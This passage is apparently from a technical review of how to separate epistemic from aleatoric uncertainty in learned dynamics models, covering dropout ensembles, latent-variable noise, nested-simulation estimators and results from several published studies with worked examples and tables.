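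Simulation researchers also reuse samples in this way. Liu and Zhang (2024), in *A Tutorial on Nested Simulation*, call this "green nested simulation" and describe it for problems such as estimating a portfolio's losses under many market scenarios. There, the distribution of the inner samples can depend on the scenario, so the program has to reweight each reused sample. A forward model needs no weights because z has the same prior under every mask.

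Sharing samples can't increase the expected excess, since the interaction is never larger than the aleatoric part that contains it. But sharing doesn't reduce the excess if z has unrelated effects in different networks. In the earlier case where one network predicts a sideways shift of z and the other predicts −z, all the aleatoric variance is interaction, and shared samples give the same expected excess as fresh ones.

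Shared samples also make the aleatoric estimate less precise. Suppose the example's weights are normally distributed and the program uses 100 masks with four latent samples each. With fresh samples, the standard error of the aleatoric trace is about 14% of its value, because the estimate uses 400 different draws of z. With shared samples, it rises to about 82%, because the same four draws determine every mask's covariance.

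The epistemic estimate has a milder version of the same problem. Even after the correction, its standard error in the example cannot fall below about 0.2 with four shared samples, however many masks the program draws. The remedy is to draw new latent samples for each small group of masks and average the results. The smallest group has two masks and two latent samples, and from its four predictions

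½ (f₁₁ − f₂₁)(f₁₂ − f₂₂)ᵀ

is an unbiased estimate of the epistemic part. Each bracket compares two masks at the same z, which removes the effect of z. The two brackets use different values of z, which removes the interaction on average.

*Disentangling Sources of Uncertainty for Active Exploration* (Lines, 2019) cites a result by Clements and colleagues that the disagreement between just two networks gives a low-variance estimate of epistemic uncertainty, in their case about an agent's total future reward. Two networks are enough to avoid bias. But for one normally distributed output at one input, a variance computed from two draws has a standard error of 1.4 times the true variance. An estimate this rough is useful only if the program averages it over many inputs or outputs.

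### The single-sample shortcut

Henaff and colleagues use the cheapest version of the shared design. At each step of a rollout, their program draws one latent sample z, runs the forward model with K masks on that same z, and adds up the variances of the outputs:

U = tr Cov_k[f(s, a, z; θ_k)].

They describe U as the trace of the epistemic part, with a single sample replacing the average over z. But the epistemic part is the covariance of averages over z, so skipping the averaging adds a systematic error as well as a random one. In expectation, U measures the epistemic part plus the whole interaction term. This sum is the second term of the reversed law, in which the program fixes z first.

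In the worked example for U, the variances across networks add up to 1.25 + 0.5z² for a given z. A draw of z = 0 gives the correct value of 1.25, a draw of z = 2 gives 3.25, and the average over all draws is 1.75. Drawing more masks would not reduce this variation, because it comes from z.

The shortcut is still far better than drawing a new z for every mask, which would penalise the total variance and make the policy avoid noisy traffic as well as unfamiliar traffic. Unlike plain noise, the extra term could be reduced with more data, so it is reasonable to include it in a penalty meant to keep a policy close to its training data. The shortcut is less suitable for reporting what share of the uncertainty is epistemic, because the interaction would count twice, once in U and once in the aleatoric part. In the example, the two figures would add up to 4.25, although the total variance is 3.75.

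Removing the interaction would require a second latent sample under each mask, which would double the number of runs. The published results don't show how much difference this would make for the highway model, because Henaff and colleagues report neither the size of the interaction nor the value of K.

Researchers use the same technique for diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to generate an image. The noise plays the role of z. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that the variance between generated samples mixes this randomness with the model's uncertainty. *EMoE* (2025) therefore gives the same starting noise to several expert subnetworks and treats their disagreement as epistemic.

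Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, also keep the noise fixed. They draw five sets of weights for the network's last layer, generate an image with each, and measure how much the images differ in the features that a separate image-recognition network extracts. They use this difference to discard the 2,000 most uncertain of 12,000 generated images. They want to know whether one particular starting noise z leads to a poor image, so fixing z is not an approximation for their purpose. In the example, they want 1.25 + 0.5z² for that z. A planner evaluates a state and an action before z is known, so for the planner the dependence on z is sampling error.

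### Normalising the penalty

To rescale U, Henaff and colleagues run the forward model over the training set and record the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of U at each rollout step t. They then replace U with

max(0, (U − μ_t)/σ_t).

The penalty is zero if the predicted state is no more uncertain than the average training state at the same step. Above that average, it rises by 1 for each standard deviation. The program multiplies the penalty by 0.5 and adds it to the driving cost.

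Subtracting μ_t also removes the average interaction at each step, but not the variation from state to state, so a state with an unusually large interaction still receives a penalty. Sampling error adds to σ_t, so drawing few masks weakens the penalty for any real increase in disagreement. Errors in U also do not average out, because the penalty is cut off at zero. For a state of exactly average uncertainty, an overestimate adds to the penalty while an underestimate changes nothing. If the normalised values on the training data followed a standard normal distribution, their average penalty would be 0.4.

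### A full grid of rollouts

Depeweg and colleagues use the full two-level design, applied to the cost of a simulated trajectory. Their letters differ from the ones used here. They draw M sets of weights and run N rollouts with each, so their M is K here and their N is M. Each rollout keeps one set of weights from start to finish and draws new noise at every step. For each time step, the program stores the costs in a grid with one row per set of weights. The variance of the row averages estimates the epistemic risk, and the average variance within rows estimates the aleatoric risk. The policy's objective adds, at every step, the square root of

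β² · (epistemic risk) + γ² · (aleatoric risk),

where the user chooses β and γ to set how strongly the policy avoids each kind of risk.

Each rollout has its own noise, and the published formula doesn't correct for it, so the epistemic estimate includes 1/N of the aleatoric risk. The published experiments, on a simulator of industrial machinery, used N = 25, which makes the excess 4% of the aleatoric risk. In a situation like the busy merge, where the aleatoric variance is 16 times the epistemic, that excess would raise the epistemic estimate by 64%.

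The excess also changes the effect of β and γ. One of their policies uses β = 4 and γ = 0, which should make it indifferent to noise. But inside the square root, the excess contributes 16/25 = 0.64 times the aleatoric risk, the same as setting γ to 0.8, so the policy is also mildly averse to noise. Subtracting the excess would fix this, but the corrected estimate can be negative, and then the square root is undefined. Increasing N is safer with this objective.

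### How to divide a fixed budget

The number of network runs is N = K × M (N now standing for the total). Suppose that the program uses fresh latent samples and the corrected estimate, and write Vₑ for the epistemic variance of one output and Vₐ for its aleatoric variance. If the predictions are normally distributed with the same noise under every mask, the variance of the estimate is approximately

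(2/N) · (M·Vₑ² + 2·Vₑ·Vₐ + Vₐ²/(M − 1)).

For a fixed amount of computation, increasing M reduces the noise in each mask average, which lowers the last term, but it also reduces the number of masks, which raises the first term. The best choice is M = 1 + Vₐ/Vₑ.

This M does not depend on the budget. Sun, Apley and Staum (2011), in *Efficient Nested Simulation for Estimating the Variance of a Conditional Expectation*, proved more generally that the best number of inner samples stays bounded as the budget grows. They noted that this number is often quite small, and called the method "one-and-a-half-level simulation" because only the number of outer samples needs to keep growing.

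Variance is easier to estimate than most quantities that depend on an inner average, because its bias has a known form that the program can subtract exactly. Liu and Zhang's tutorial covers quantiles and the probability of a large loss, for which the number of samples has to grow at both levels. Under the standard method, the best number of inner samples grows as the cube root of the budget, and the typical error falls only as the inverse cube root of the budget instead of the inverse square root.

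The ratio of noise to ignorance determines how expensive the estimate is. The table shows roughly how many runs are needed for a standard error of 10% of the epistemic variance:

| Situation | Vₑ | Vₐ | Best M | Runs at best M | Runs at M = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet lane | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Busy merge | 0.25 | 4 | 17 | 13,000 | 58,000 |

The best M depends on the two variances the program estimates, so the program needs a small pilot run to choose M. Goda's estimator always uses two runs per mask, so it avoids this step, but at the busy merge it would need more than four times as many runs as the best design.

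Sharing latent samples across masks changes these figures greatly. If the interaction is zero, the noise cancels completely and one shared sample is enough. About 200 runs, one per mask, would then give the same 10% error in either situation. This is the strongest argument for Henaff and colleagues' design, but it depends on z having nearly the same effect under every mask.

More training data makes the epistemic part harder to measure. In Lam and Qian's setting, the variance due to limited data falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the amount of data, while the simulation noise stays the same. They prove that the number of runs must grow faster than n for the relative error to vanish. They therefore resample only a fraction of the data, which makes the variance larger and easier to measure, and then multiply the result by that fraction. An ensemble could copy this by training each network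 on less data, but the rescaling is valid only if the variance between networks falls as 1/n, which the theory establishes for smooth statistics but not for neural networks.

An extra latent sample takes less computation than an extra mask. In the highway model, one part of the network encodes the last 20 states, and another part decodes the sum of that encoding and the latent variable into a prediction. Dropout acts at every layer, so each new mask requires a complete run, but a program can encode the states once per mask and repeat only the decoding for each latent sample. This favours a somewhat larger M than the formula gives. Jazbec and colleagues reduce the computation needed to obtain different networks by treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain, but this leaves out any disagreement that would arise in earlier layers.

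Depeweg and colleagues used 50 sets of weights, 25 rollouts for each and 100 steps per rollout, so a single estimate of the objective takes 125,000 network evaluations. Training a policy took about 18 hours on one processor, even though the network was small and the state had far fewer dimensions than a traffic image. Henaff and colleagues' shortcut needs only K evaluations for each step of one rollout.

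### Large states and few masks

The rank limit of K − 1 described earlier distorts the shape of the estimated covariance matrix. Suppose the true epistemic variance were 1 in every direction of the highway model's 8,428 outputs and the program used ten masks. The estimated matrix would show a variance of roughly 936 in each of nine directions and exactly zero in the other 8,419. Its trace would be about right, but its shape would depend on which masks the program happened to draw. An estimate of zero in some direction means only that these ten masks did not differ there, and the true epistemic variance may be just as large there as in any other direction.

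The bias correction makes this worse for the full matrix. In a direction where the mask averages do not differ, the plain estimate is zero, so subtracting Â/M leaves a negative variance. The corrected matrix is still unbiased, but it is no longer a valid covariance matrix, so a Kalman filter could not use it directly.

The trace avoids both problems, because the program can compute each output's variance separately without building a matrix of 71 million entries. The same is true of any weighted sum of outputs chosen in advance, such as a car's position one second later. A program that needs a full matrix can compute it for only a few outputs. For the four numbers that describe the car's position and velocity, five masks are enough to give the matrix full rank, but a precise estimate requires many more.

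The precision of the estimated trace depends on how the disagreement is distributed across directions. If all of it lies along one direction, as in the worked example, ten masks give a standard error of about 47% for normally distributed weights. If it is spread evenly over thousands of independent directions, the errors mostly cancel and ten masks give an accurate estimate. Neighbouring pixels of a predicted car move together, so the highway model must lie between these extremes.

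### Differentiating the estimate

To train a policy, a program needs to know how the penalty changes when the action changes. Each masked network is differentiable, and so are the variance and the trace. If the program holds the masks and the latent sample fixed, the gradient of U with respect to the action is

∂U/∂a = 2/(K − 1) · Σ_k (∂f_k/∂a)ᵀ(f_k − f̄),

where f_k is the prediction under mask k. A gradient step against U moves the action in the direction that brings the masked predictions closer together. In Henaff and colleagues' method, the weights of the forward model stay fixed during this stage, so the policy can lower the penalty only by choosing different actions. The gradient passes back through every step of the rollout, and an early action therefore receives part of the penalty for the uncertain states that it leads to later.

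Because the distributions of the masks and of z do not depend on the action, the gradient from one random draw is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of U's expected value, and the errors average out over many training steps. A single latent sample can therefore be enough for training, even though it measures the uncertainty in any one state poorly. But U is biased, so the average gradient pushes the policy away from states with a large interaction as well as from states with a large epistemic part.

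Later operations on the estimate can spoil this property. The cut-off at zero removes the gradient wherever the estimated uncertainty is below average, so this term gives the policy no gradient toward lower uncertainty than that of a typical training state. The slope of Depeweg and colleagues' square root is 1/(2√x), which grows without limit as the risk x approaches zero, so small sampling errors can produce large gradients where the model's uncertainty is lowest. Adding a small constant under the root limits the slope.

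## Does the latent variable capture the irreducible noise?

The sampling methods in the previous section estimate E_θ[Cov_z(f)], the spread that z causes in the predictions. This spread equals the noise in the world only if z represents exactly what the state and action leave undetermined. In practice, z can miss part of the noise or capture variation that the network should have predicted from its inputs, and drawing more latent samples corrects neither error.

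### Noise that the latent variable leaves out

The highway model's loss already allows for a Gaussian error of variance β/2 on each output, so using z for noise that this error covers does not lower the loss. Suppose one output has normally distributed noise of variance V, and the network can add a multiple of z to its mean prediction. The multiple that minimises the loss gives a sampled variance of V − β/2, or zero if V is below β/2. With V = 4 and β = 2, the sampled aleatoric variance is 3. The other 1 stays in the residual, the difference between the recorded next state and the prediction, and the covariance of f does not include it.

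If β is 8 or more in this example, the network's output does not depend on z and the encoder outputs the prior for every input, which is called posterior collapse. The sampled aleatoric part is then zero however noisy the traffic is, and the split counts all the remaining variance as model ignorance.

With many outputs, a similar threshold applies to each independent direction of variation. When a neighbouring car changes lane, many pixels change together, which gives one direction with a large variance that z can capture. But if 2,000 pixels each have independent noise of variance 0.5, their total variance is 1,000, and at β = 2 the best z captures none of it. The highway model's samples show different futures, so its z has not collapsed completely, but the residual could still contain a lot of noise.

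Depeweg and colleagues avoid the omission by writing the outcome as f(s, a, z; θ) + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with a diagonal covariance matrix Σ. They count both z and ε as aleatoric, so the aleatoric part becomes

E_θ[Cov_z(f)] + Σ.

The epistemic part does not change, because ε has mean zero in every network.

One of their test problems shows why both terms matter. The outcome is 10 sin(x) or 10 cos(x) with equal probability, plus noise ε of variance 1. At x = 0 the two curves are 10 apart, so the choice between them contributes a variance of 25 and ε contributes 1. Near x = 0.79 the curves cross and the choice makes no difference. A noise estimate based only on the covariance of f would be zero there, although the true variance is still 1.

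The equivalent correction for the highway model would be to add β/2 to its sampled variances, but this works only if β matches the data. In the example with V = 4, the corrected total is right at β = 2. At β = 10, the network's output doesn't depend on z, and the corrected total is 5 instead of 4.

Recordings kept out of training can be used to check the aleatoric estimate. The average squared error of a network's mean prediction on these recordings equals the true noise variance plus the squared difference between the predicted and true means, so this error is an upper limit on the noise variance. An aleatoric estimate above the limit must be too high, while one far below it means either that the estimate leaves out some of the noise or that the mean prediction is poor.

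### When the latent variable carries the effect of the action

During training, the encoder receives the next state, which also reveals what the action did. If the car braked, z can carry the information that it slowed down, so the network can reconstruct the next state without using the action. At prediction time, z is random, so the model predicts random braking and responds too weakly to the actual braking action.

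Suppose the change in the gap to the car ahead is a + n, where a is the effect of the car's own action and n is the other driver's contribution. Let their variances in the recordings be 1 and 0.25. A model in which z carries half the effect of the action predicts a/2 plus noise. To match the recordings, the noise must have the same variance as the remaining a/2 + n, which is 0.5. The model therefore halves the effect of the action and doubles the aleatoric variance. The held-out check does not detect this mistake, because the error of the mean prediction also has variance 0.5.

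Henaff and colleagues address the problem with z-dropout. For each training example, they take z from the prior with probability p_u and from the encoder otherwise. A value from the prior carries no information about the next state, so the network can lower its error on those examples only by using the states and actions.

They tested the method by training driving policies on models with and without it. They also trained policies both with z drawn from the prior and with z inferred by the encoder from the recorded future. A run counts as a success if the car reaches the end of the road segment without hitting another car or leaving the road.

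| Source of z during policy training | Success with z-dropout | Success without | Mean distance with z-dropout | Mean distance without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 72.1% | 63.6% | 168.2 m | 157.4 m |
| Recorded future | 30.8% | 19.2% | 126.1 m | 86.0 m |

The size of z-dropout's benefit is uncertain. This comparison has no error bars. In the main results, which average three training runs, the same two methods score 74.8% and 71.8% with z from the prior. The gap between inferring z and sampling it from the prior is much larger. Henaff and colleagues suggest that latent values inferred from one recording depend strongly on each other and can together override the policy's actions, while independent draws from the prior partly cancel out. Their videos support this, since the model without z-dropout responds less to actions, especially when z is inferred.

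But z-dropout closes little of that gap. Inferring z lowers success by 41 percentage points with z-dropout and by 44 without it. Either z still carries much of the action's effect, or inferred values harm the policy for another reason. For example, they may limit training to only one of the possible futures from each starting state.

The highway data allow a more direct test. Henaff and colleagues computed each recorded action from the change in the car's velocity, so the current velocity and the action together determine the next velocity. Given both, the aleatoric variance of the car's next velocity is therefore close to zero. If sampling z changes the predicted velocity, z carries information that the model should get from the action.

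z-dropout can also make the aleatoric estimate too low. On examples where z comes from the prior, any effect of z adds to the squared error, so training shrinks that effect. If the encoder's values keep the scale of the prior and we ignore the KL term, the best network reproduces only (1 − p_u)² of the noise variance. That is 81% for p_u = 0.1 and 25% for p_u = 0.5. The driving results cannot reveal this loss, because the policy's uncertainty penalty does not use the aleatoric part.

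### Different divisions can fit the data equally well

The action problem is one case of a more general ambiguity, which statisticians call non-identifiability. Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2019) prove in *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* that a network's weights can account for more of the training data and its latent variables for less, or the reverse, without changing the fit.

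Their simplest example has a single unit. Leaving out its activation function, the outcome is y = W(x + z), where x is the input and W is the weight. For any nonzero constant C, the replacements

Ŵ = W/C and ẑ = (C − 1)x + Cz

give exactly the same outcomes on the training data. Take W = 2 and C = 0.8. The new weight is 2.5, and each new latent value is −0.2x + 0.8z, which depends on x. For a new input, the program draws z from the prior without regard to x. The predicted slope is then 25% too steep, and the noise variance is 6.25 instead of 4.

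The standard normal prior on z favours the wrong solution. If x² averages 4 over the data, the squared latent values average 0.8 under the wrong solution and 1 under the true one. Smaller values are more probable under a standard normal distribution, so each data point adds about 0.1 to the log-probability of the wrong solution. The prior on W applies only once, so it cannot offset an advantage that grows with every data point. Yacoby and colleagues prove that this happens for any bounded prior on the weights, provided that the average of x² exceeds the variance of z, and they extend the result to networks with one hidden layer. In the most extreme case, each latent value encodes the outcome itself and the network ignores x, so the model treats everything it could have predicted from x as noise.

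In this example, the held-out check would detect the problem, because the mean prediction of 2.5x has an average squared error of 5, which is below the estimated noise variance of 6.25.

The theorem concerns the single most probable combination of weights and latent values. Yacoby and colleagues leave open whether averaging over the exact posterior for the weights gives a wrong split, but they did find problems with approximate methods. On the data with two crossing curves, they tried several starting points, including the true weights, and kept the solution with the best training objective. In four out of five random draws of the data, the selected model fitted poorly and put probability where there were no data.

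They also compared the resulting splits with one from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that researchers use as a reference for small networks because it samples from the exact posterior if it runs long enough. Standard variational training, which minimises the KL divergence to the posterior, failed to identify the regions where the data were noisiest. Yacoby and colleagues' method produced an aleatoric part that closely resembled the reference. Both methods underestimated the epistemic part where data were sparse. These comparisons were made visually, from plots of the entropy version of the split.

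Depeweg and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that the result depends on the training objective. They fit the approximate posterior by minimising an α-divergence, one of a family of measures that includes the usual variational objective at α = 0. Their split resembled the one from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at α = 1, but not at α = 0.5 or 0. The highway model uses the α = 0 objective, so the good results at α = 1 are not evidence for its split. α-divergences can give better uncertainty estimates, as Henaff and colleagues acknowledge, but they require several weight samples per training step, which takes too much memory for video.

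The fix by Yacoby and colleagues, *noise-constrained approximate inference*, has two steps:

1. Train an ordinary network without latent variables and use its weights as the starting point, with every latent mean set to zero. The model then begins by predicting as much as it can from the inputs.
2. Continue training with penalties on the latent means. The penalties discourage correlation with the inputs and outcomes, and departures from a normal distribution.

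Henaff and colleagues' training schedule resembles the first step. They trained the highway model for 200,000 updates without a latent variable and then for another 200,000 with one.

The fix improved the average log-likelihood of held-out data on all five synthetic and six real datasets. The table shows results for four of them. Mutual information here measures how much information the latent means contain about the inputs, and should be low.

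| Dataset | Mutual information, standard | Mutual information, with fix | Held-out log-likelihood, standard | Held-out log-likelihood, with fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depeweg (synthetic) | 0.43 | 0.03 | −2.34 | −1.97 |
| Heavy Tail (synthetic) | 0.24 | 0.04 | −1.87 | −1.43 |
| Yuan (synthetic) | 0.24 | 0.28 | −1.28 | −1.21 |
| Lidar (real) | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

On the last two datasets, predictions improved even though the latent means became more dependent on the inputs, so removing that dependence cannot fully explain the improvement. The starting point seems to matter a great deal, since the first step alone gave the same results as the full method on the Depeweg and Yuan data. All the networks were small, with at most 50 units per layer. Yacoby and colleagues do not consider the method ready for safety-critical use.

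### When the model overestimates the noise

*On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Becker and Neumann, 2022) found that recurrent state space models systematically overestimate aleatoric uncertainty. PlaNet and Dreamer, two agents that learn to control simulated bodies from images, use these as their dynamics models. A single image does not show everything about the system, so the model keeps an estimate of a hidden state and updates it as new images arrive. The model's aleatoric uncertainty is the variance it predicts for the transition from one hidden state to the next.

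The overestimate arises because training infers each hidden state using only the images up to that moment, so later images cannot correct the estimate. If a new image contradicts the previous estimate, the model must attribute the whole discrepancy to the transition. Becker and Neumann compare this to being told that a box contains a hamster and then seeing a cat jump out. Someone who cannot revise the first belief must conclude that hamsters sometimes turn into cats. The alternative, smoothing, also uses later images to estimate earlier states.

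They isolated the effect in a system whose true parameters are known. The system has a four-dimensional state that oscillates with slight damping, a transition variance of 0.01 and a sensor variance of 0.025. They learned the transition matrix and the transition variance from 1,000 sequences of 50 steps and fixed everything else at its true value. Training with smoothing recovered the transition variance of 0.01. The standard objective gave a much larger variance, and its transition matrix was about ten times further from the true one. Using a neural network instead of an exact formula for the smoothing made no difference, so the error comes from the objective.

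An inflated transition variance makes a model weight new measurements too heavily. If the previous state is known exactly, the transition variance is 0.01, and the sensor variance is 0.025, the best estimate puts a weight of 0.01/0.035, or 29%, on the new reading. Inflating the transition variance to 0.1 raises that weight to 80%, so the estimate picks up more of the sensor noise.

The highway model treats the recorded positions as exact, so it has no hidden-state estimate to revise, but errors in those positions can have a similar effect. If the camera tracking places a car half a metre too far forward in one frame and correctly in the next, the model treats the correction as movement. Some of its aleatoric variance may therefore come from tracking errors instead of the drivers' behaviour.

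Correcting the inference made the agents worse. Becker and Neumann added smoothing to the recurrent model, and then designed a replacement, the Variational Recurrent Kalman Network (VRKN). Its encoder turns each image into a measurement of the hidden state with its own uncertainty. The transitions are linear around the current estimate, so the Kalman equations can perform the smoothing exactly without any extra learned parameters. Dropout in the transition network represents epistemic uncertainty. The table gives the plain average of their final scores on eight standard tasks with the Dreamer agent, each scored out of 1,000:

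| Model | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state space model | 695 | 692 |
| The same model with smoothing | 578 | 603 |
| VRKN | 524 | 715 |

Becker and Neumann argue that the overestimated noise acts as a regulariser. It gives unlikely events a higher probability, which prevents the confident wrong predictions that a policy could exploit. Epistemic uncertainty has this effect in other methods. The results fit this explanation, since dropout does not improve the model with inflated noise but raises the VRKN's score by 191 points.

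The evidence is indirect, though. The smoothing version of the recurrent model uses an extra network that reads future images during training but receives only the current image when the agent acts. This mismatch could explain its lower score, and Becker and Neumann themselves consider the extra network a poor design. A more informative test would be to inflate the transition variance of the VRKN without dropout and see whether its score recovers.

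The standard tasks are almost deterministic, so an inflated noise estimate does little harm there. Becker and Neumann also built versions with incomplete observations and random disturbances to the actions. When the agent received only every fourth to eighth image, the recurrent model averaged 295 over four tasks and the VRKN averaged 497. With walls sliding across the image, the recurrent model averaged 685 and the VRKN 752. With floating discs as obstacles, however, the recurrent model did slightly better on one of the four tasks.

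These results show that an agent can perform well with a wrong aleatoric estimate, so good control is weak evidence that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is correct. In the recurrent model, the variance labelled as noise in the world includes errors in the model's state estimates. That variance may help the agent because it makes up for missing epistemic uncertainty.

### Estimating the noise without a latent variable

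*Disentangling Uncertainties by Learning Compressed Data Representation* (An, Hou and Du, 2025) uses no latent variable. Its network takes a state, an action and a candidate next state, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Training raises the score of recorded transitions and lowers the score of others. To predict, the program scatters candidates over the state space and moves them towards higher scores, adding some random noise at each step. It keeps every candidate whose score passes a threshold and uses the standard deviation of this set as the aleatoric estimate.

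If no candidate passes, the epistemic estimate is 1. Otherwise, it is the average of two terms, one that measures how sparse the training data are near the input and one that depends on the highest score and how much the scores vary during the search. The two estimates are on different scales and do not add up to a total variance, so this is not an instance of the law of total covariance.

Without z, posterior collapse cannot occur and no latent value can absorb the effect of the action. But the method can misestimate noise because, as An and colleagues acknowledge, its score reflects whether similar transitions exist in the data, not how common they are. In the merging example, cars end up at 0 or 4 metres. If the accepted candidates are split evenly between the two positions, the estimated aleatoric standard deviation is 2 metres whether half of the drivers merge or only 5%. The correct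 value when 5% merge is 0.87 metres.

The main experiment simulates a robot that explores a room and records the temperature at each position. One region has random temperatures, and the robot can't enter another. The models predict temperature from position, so this is a test of regression and not of next-state prediction. An and colleagues measured how well each uncertainty estimate picks out its region, using the probability that a random point inside the region scores higher than one outside (0.5 is chance):

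| Method | Finding the random region | Finding the unvisited region |
|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues' model | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Deep evidential regression | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Dropout | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Ensemble | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Deep evidential regression, in which one network outputs the parameters of a distribution over predictions, was slightly better at finding the random region on a second measure that gives false alarms more weight. The near-perfect result for the unvisited region is less impressive than it looks, because the epistemic estimate includes a direct measure of data density and the region contains no data. The comparison leaves out networks with latent inputs, so it does not show whether the new method separates noise from ignorance better than the split used by Depeweg and colleagues or by Henaff and colleagues. The new method would be difficult to apply to traffic images,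 since An and colleagues report that training becomes computationally demanding when the state has many dimensions.

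## Does variation across dropout masks measure what the model does not know?

How well the epistemic part, Cov_θ(E_z[f]), measures model ignorance depends on the set of networks being compared. A measure of model ignorance should shrink as relevant data arrive and grow for inputs far from the data. With a fixed dropout rate, the variation across masks does not shrink with more data in the simplest models, and in small experiments it barely grows away from the data.

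### One weight

Consider a model with a single weight w that predicts y = wx. Dropout sets the weight to zero with probability p, and the usual rescaling divides a surviving weight by 1 − p to keep the average prediction at wx. Each mask then predicts either 0 or wx/(1 − p), and the variance across masks is

w²x² · p/(1 − p).

At the highway model's rate of p = 0.1, this is 0.11·w²x². The formula does not contain the number of data points N, so N can affect the result only through the trained value of w.

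For linear models, Bayes' rule gives an exact variance to compare with the variance across dropout masks. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Yarin Gal's doctoral thesis, derives both this exact variance and the weight that dropout training finds. If the noise has variance 1 and the prior on w is standard normal, the prediction has variance x²/(Σxᵢ² + 1), where the sum runs over the N training inputs. This falls roughly as 1/N. The table compares the two variances at x = 1, for a true slope of 2 and training inputs whose squares average 1, and ignores chance errors in the fitted slope.

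| Data points | Exact Bayesian variance | Dropout variance at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.36 |

The dropout variance rises with more data because weight decay then pulls w less strongly towards zero. The dropout variance is less than a fifth of the exact value with one data point and about 360 times the exact value with 1,000.

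Ian Osband raised this objection in a 2016 workshop paper, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved a version of it for any network and any loss. Duplicating the whole dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, because training minimises an average over the data plus a regulariser, and copying every data point does not change the average. They call the lemma somewhat contrived. The lemma also assumes a fixed regulariser, whereas in the Bayesian derivation of dropout the weight decay weakens as N grows. But the table includes that adjustment, which makes the variance rise.

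Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected Osband's calculation and extended it. Their model adds up H weights, each subject to dropout, and learns to predict a set of numbers with mean ȳ. For large H, the variance across masks is approximately

ȳ² · p/((1 − p)H).

The variance across dropout masks depends on the dropout rate, the size of the network and the size of its output, but not on the amount of data or how noisy they are. Verdoja and Kyrki checked this by fitting a network with 500 weights to 3,200 numbers averaging 10. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the variance across masks was 0.058 when the numbers had a standard deviation of 1, and 0.076 when it was 10. The variance of the sample mean for the same numbers would be 0.0003 and 0.031, respectively.

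The dependence on ȳ² is awkward for a planner because a large prediction may still be a familiar one. Verdoja and Kyrki saw the same scaling in a small nonlinear network. If the highway model behaves this way, predictions will vary more across dropout masks for an image with many bright rectangles than for an empty road, no matter how common heavy traffic is in the recordings. Verdoja and Kyrki suggest using dropout only in the inner layers, since nonlinear layers after the last dropout layer can weaken the effect, but the highway model uses dropout at every layer.

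They also found a case where the variance disappears. They trained the network on noisy data with a constant mean and gave its last layer a bias, which is a number that is added to the output and that dropout does not affect. Training reduced all the weights to zero and made the bias equal to the mean, so every mask gave the same prediction.

### Learning the dropout rate

One reply to Osband is that the dropout rate should depend on the data. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, agree that a fixed rate is a defect, because the network can then reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking weights that it needs to fit the data. Their method learns the rate together with the weights. To do so, it restores a term that ordinary dropout training leaves out because it is constant when p is fixed. For a layer with H inputs, the loss per data point includes

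−(H/N) · [−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

The bracketed expression is the entropy of one mask entry, which is largest at p = 0.5. This term therefore pushes the dropout rate towards 0.5, most strongly in wide layers with little data. The data-fitting term pushes the rate towards zero and dominates as N grows.

Gradient methods cannot adjust p through a mask of zeros and ones. Gal and colleagues therefore replace each yes-or-no decision to drop a unit with a number between 0 and 1:

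sigmoid((1/t) · [ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(u/(1 − u))]),

where u is a uniform random number. When the temperature t is small, nearly all the values lie close to 0 or 1, but the expression still has a gradient with respect to p.

They tested the method on data from a straight line with noise of standard deviation 1. As the dataset grew from 10 to 10,000 points, the learned dropout rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, the epistemic estimate shrank, and the noise estimate approached 1. These changes are in the right direction, but the dropout rate p responds slowly. The factor p/(1 − p) fell from about 1 to between 0.25 and 0.67, while the exact variance for a straight line would fall about a thousandfold. Any further reduction in the epistemic estimate has to come from changes in the weights.

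In the one-weight model, a learned rate has the opposite problem and makes the variance too small. Dropout allows only two values for the weight, zero and the fitted value, and the best rate is the probability of zero under Bayes' rule when those are the only candidates. With three data points, the rate is 1.1% and the variance is 0.02, while the exact variance is 0.25. With ten data points, the rate is about one in 80 million, so the variance is almost zero even though the data have not yet determined the slope precisely. *Deep Insights* proves that the best rate in a linear model goes to zero with unlimited data, but this does not mean that it falls at the right speed. Osband and colleagues make the same point about Concrete Dropout in general.

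Using the training objective to set the dropout rate can also give a poor rate. In one of Gal's experiments in *Deep Insights*, the objective was better with a rate of 0.5 than with no dropout, although the network without dropout assigned higher probability to held-out data. With a thousand times more data, the objective and the held-out results agreed.

*A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues, 2021) sets the dropout rate by feedback instead. The method raises the rate when the network performs better on its training data than on separate validation data, and lowers it when the gap closes. They tested it on photographs of cats and dogs, counting a prediction as a success if it was either right and confident or wrong and uncertain. Their method and Concrete Dropout both succeeded about 76% of the time, compared with 71% for fixed-rate dropout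 and 72% for a network without dropout.

### Disagreement away from the data

Dropout might still identify unfamiliar inputs even if the overall scale of its variance is wrong. Training pushes the masked networks toward similar predictions only where there are data, so in a nonlinear network, different masks could extrapolate differently.

This cannot work for a gap between two clusters of data if the network has only one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. With dropout on that layer, the variance of one output is

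p/(1 − p) · Σⱼ vⱼ² hⱼ(x)²,

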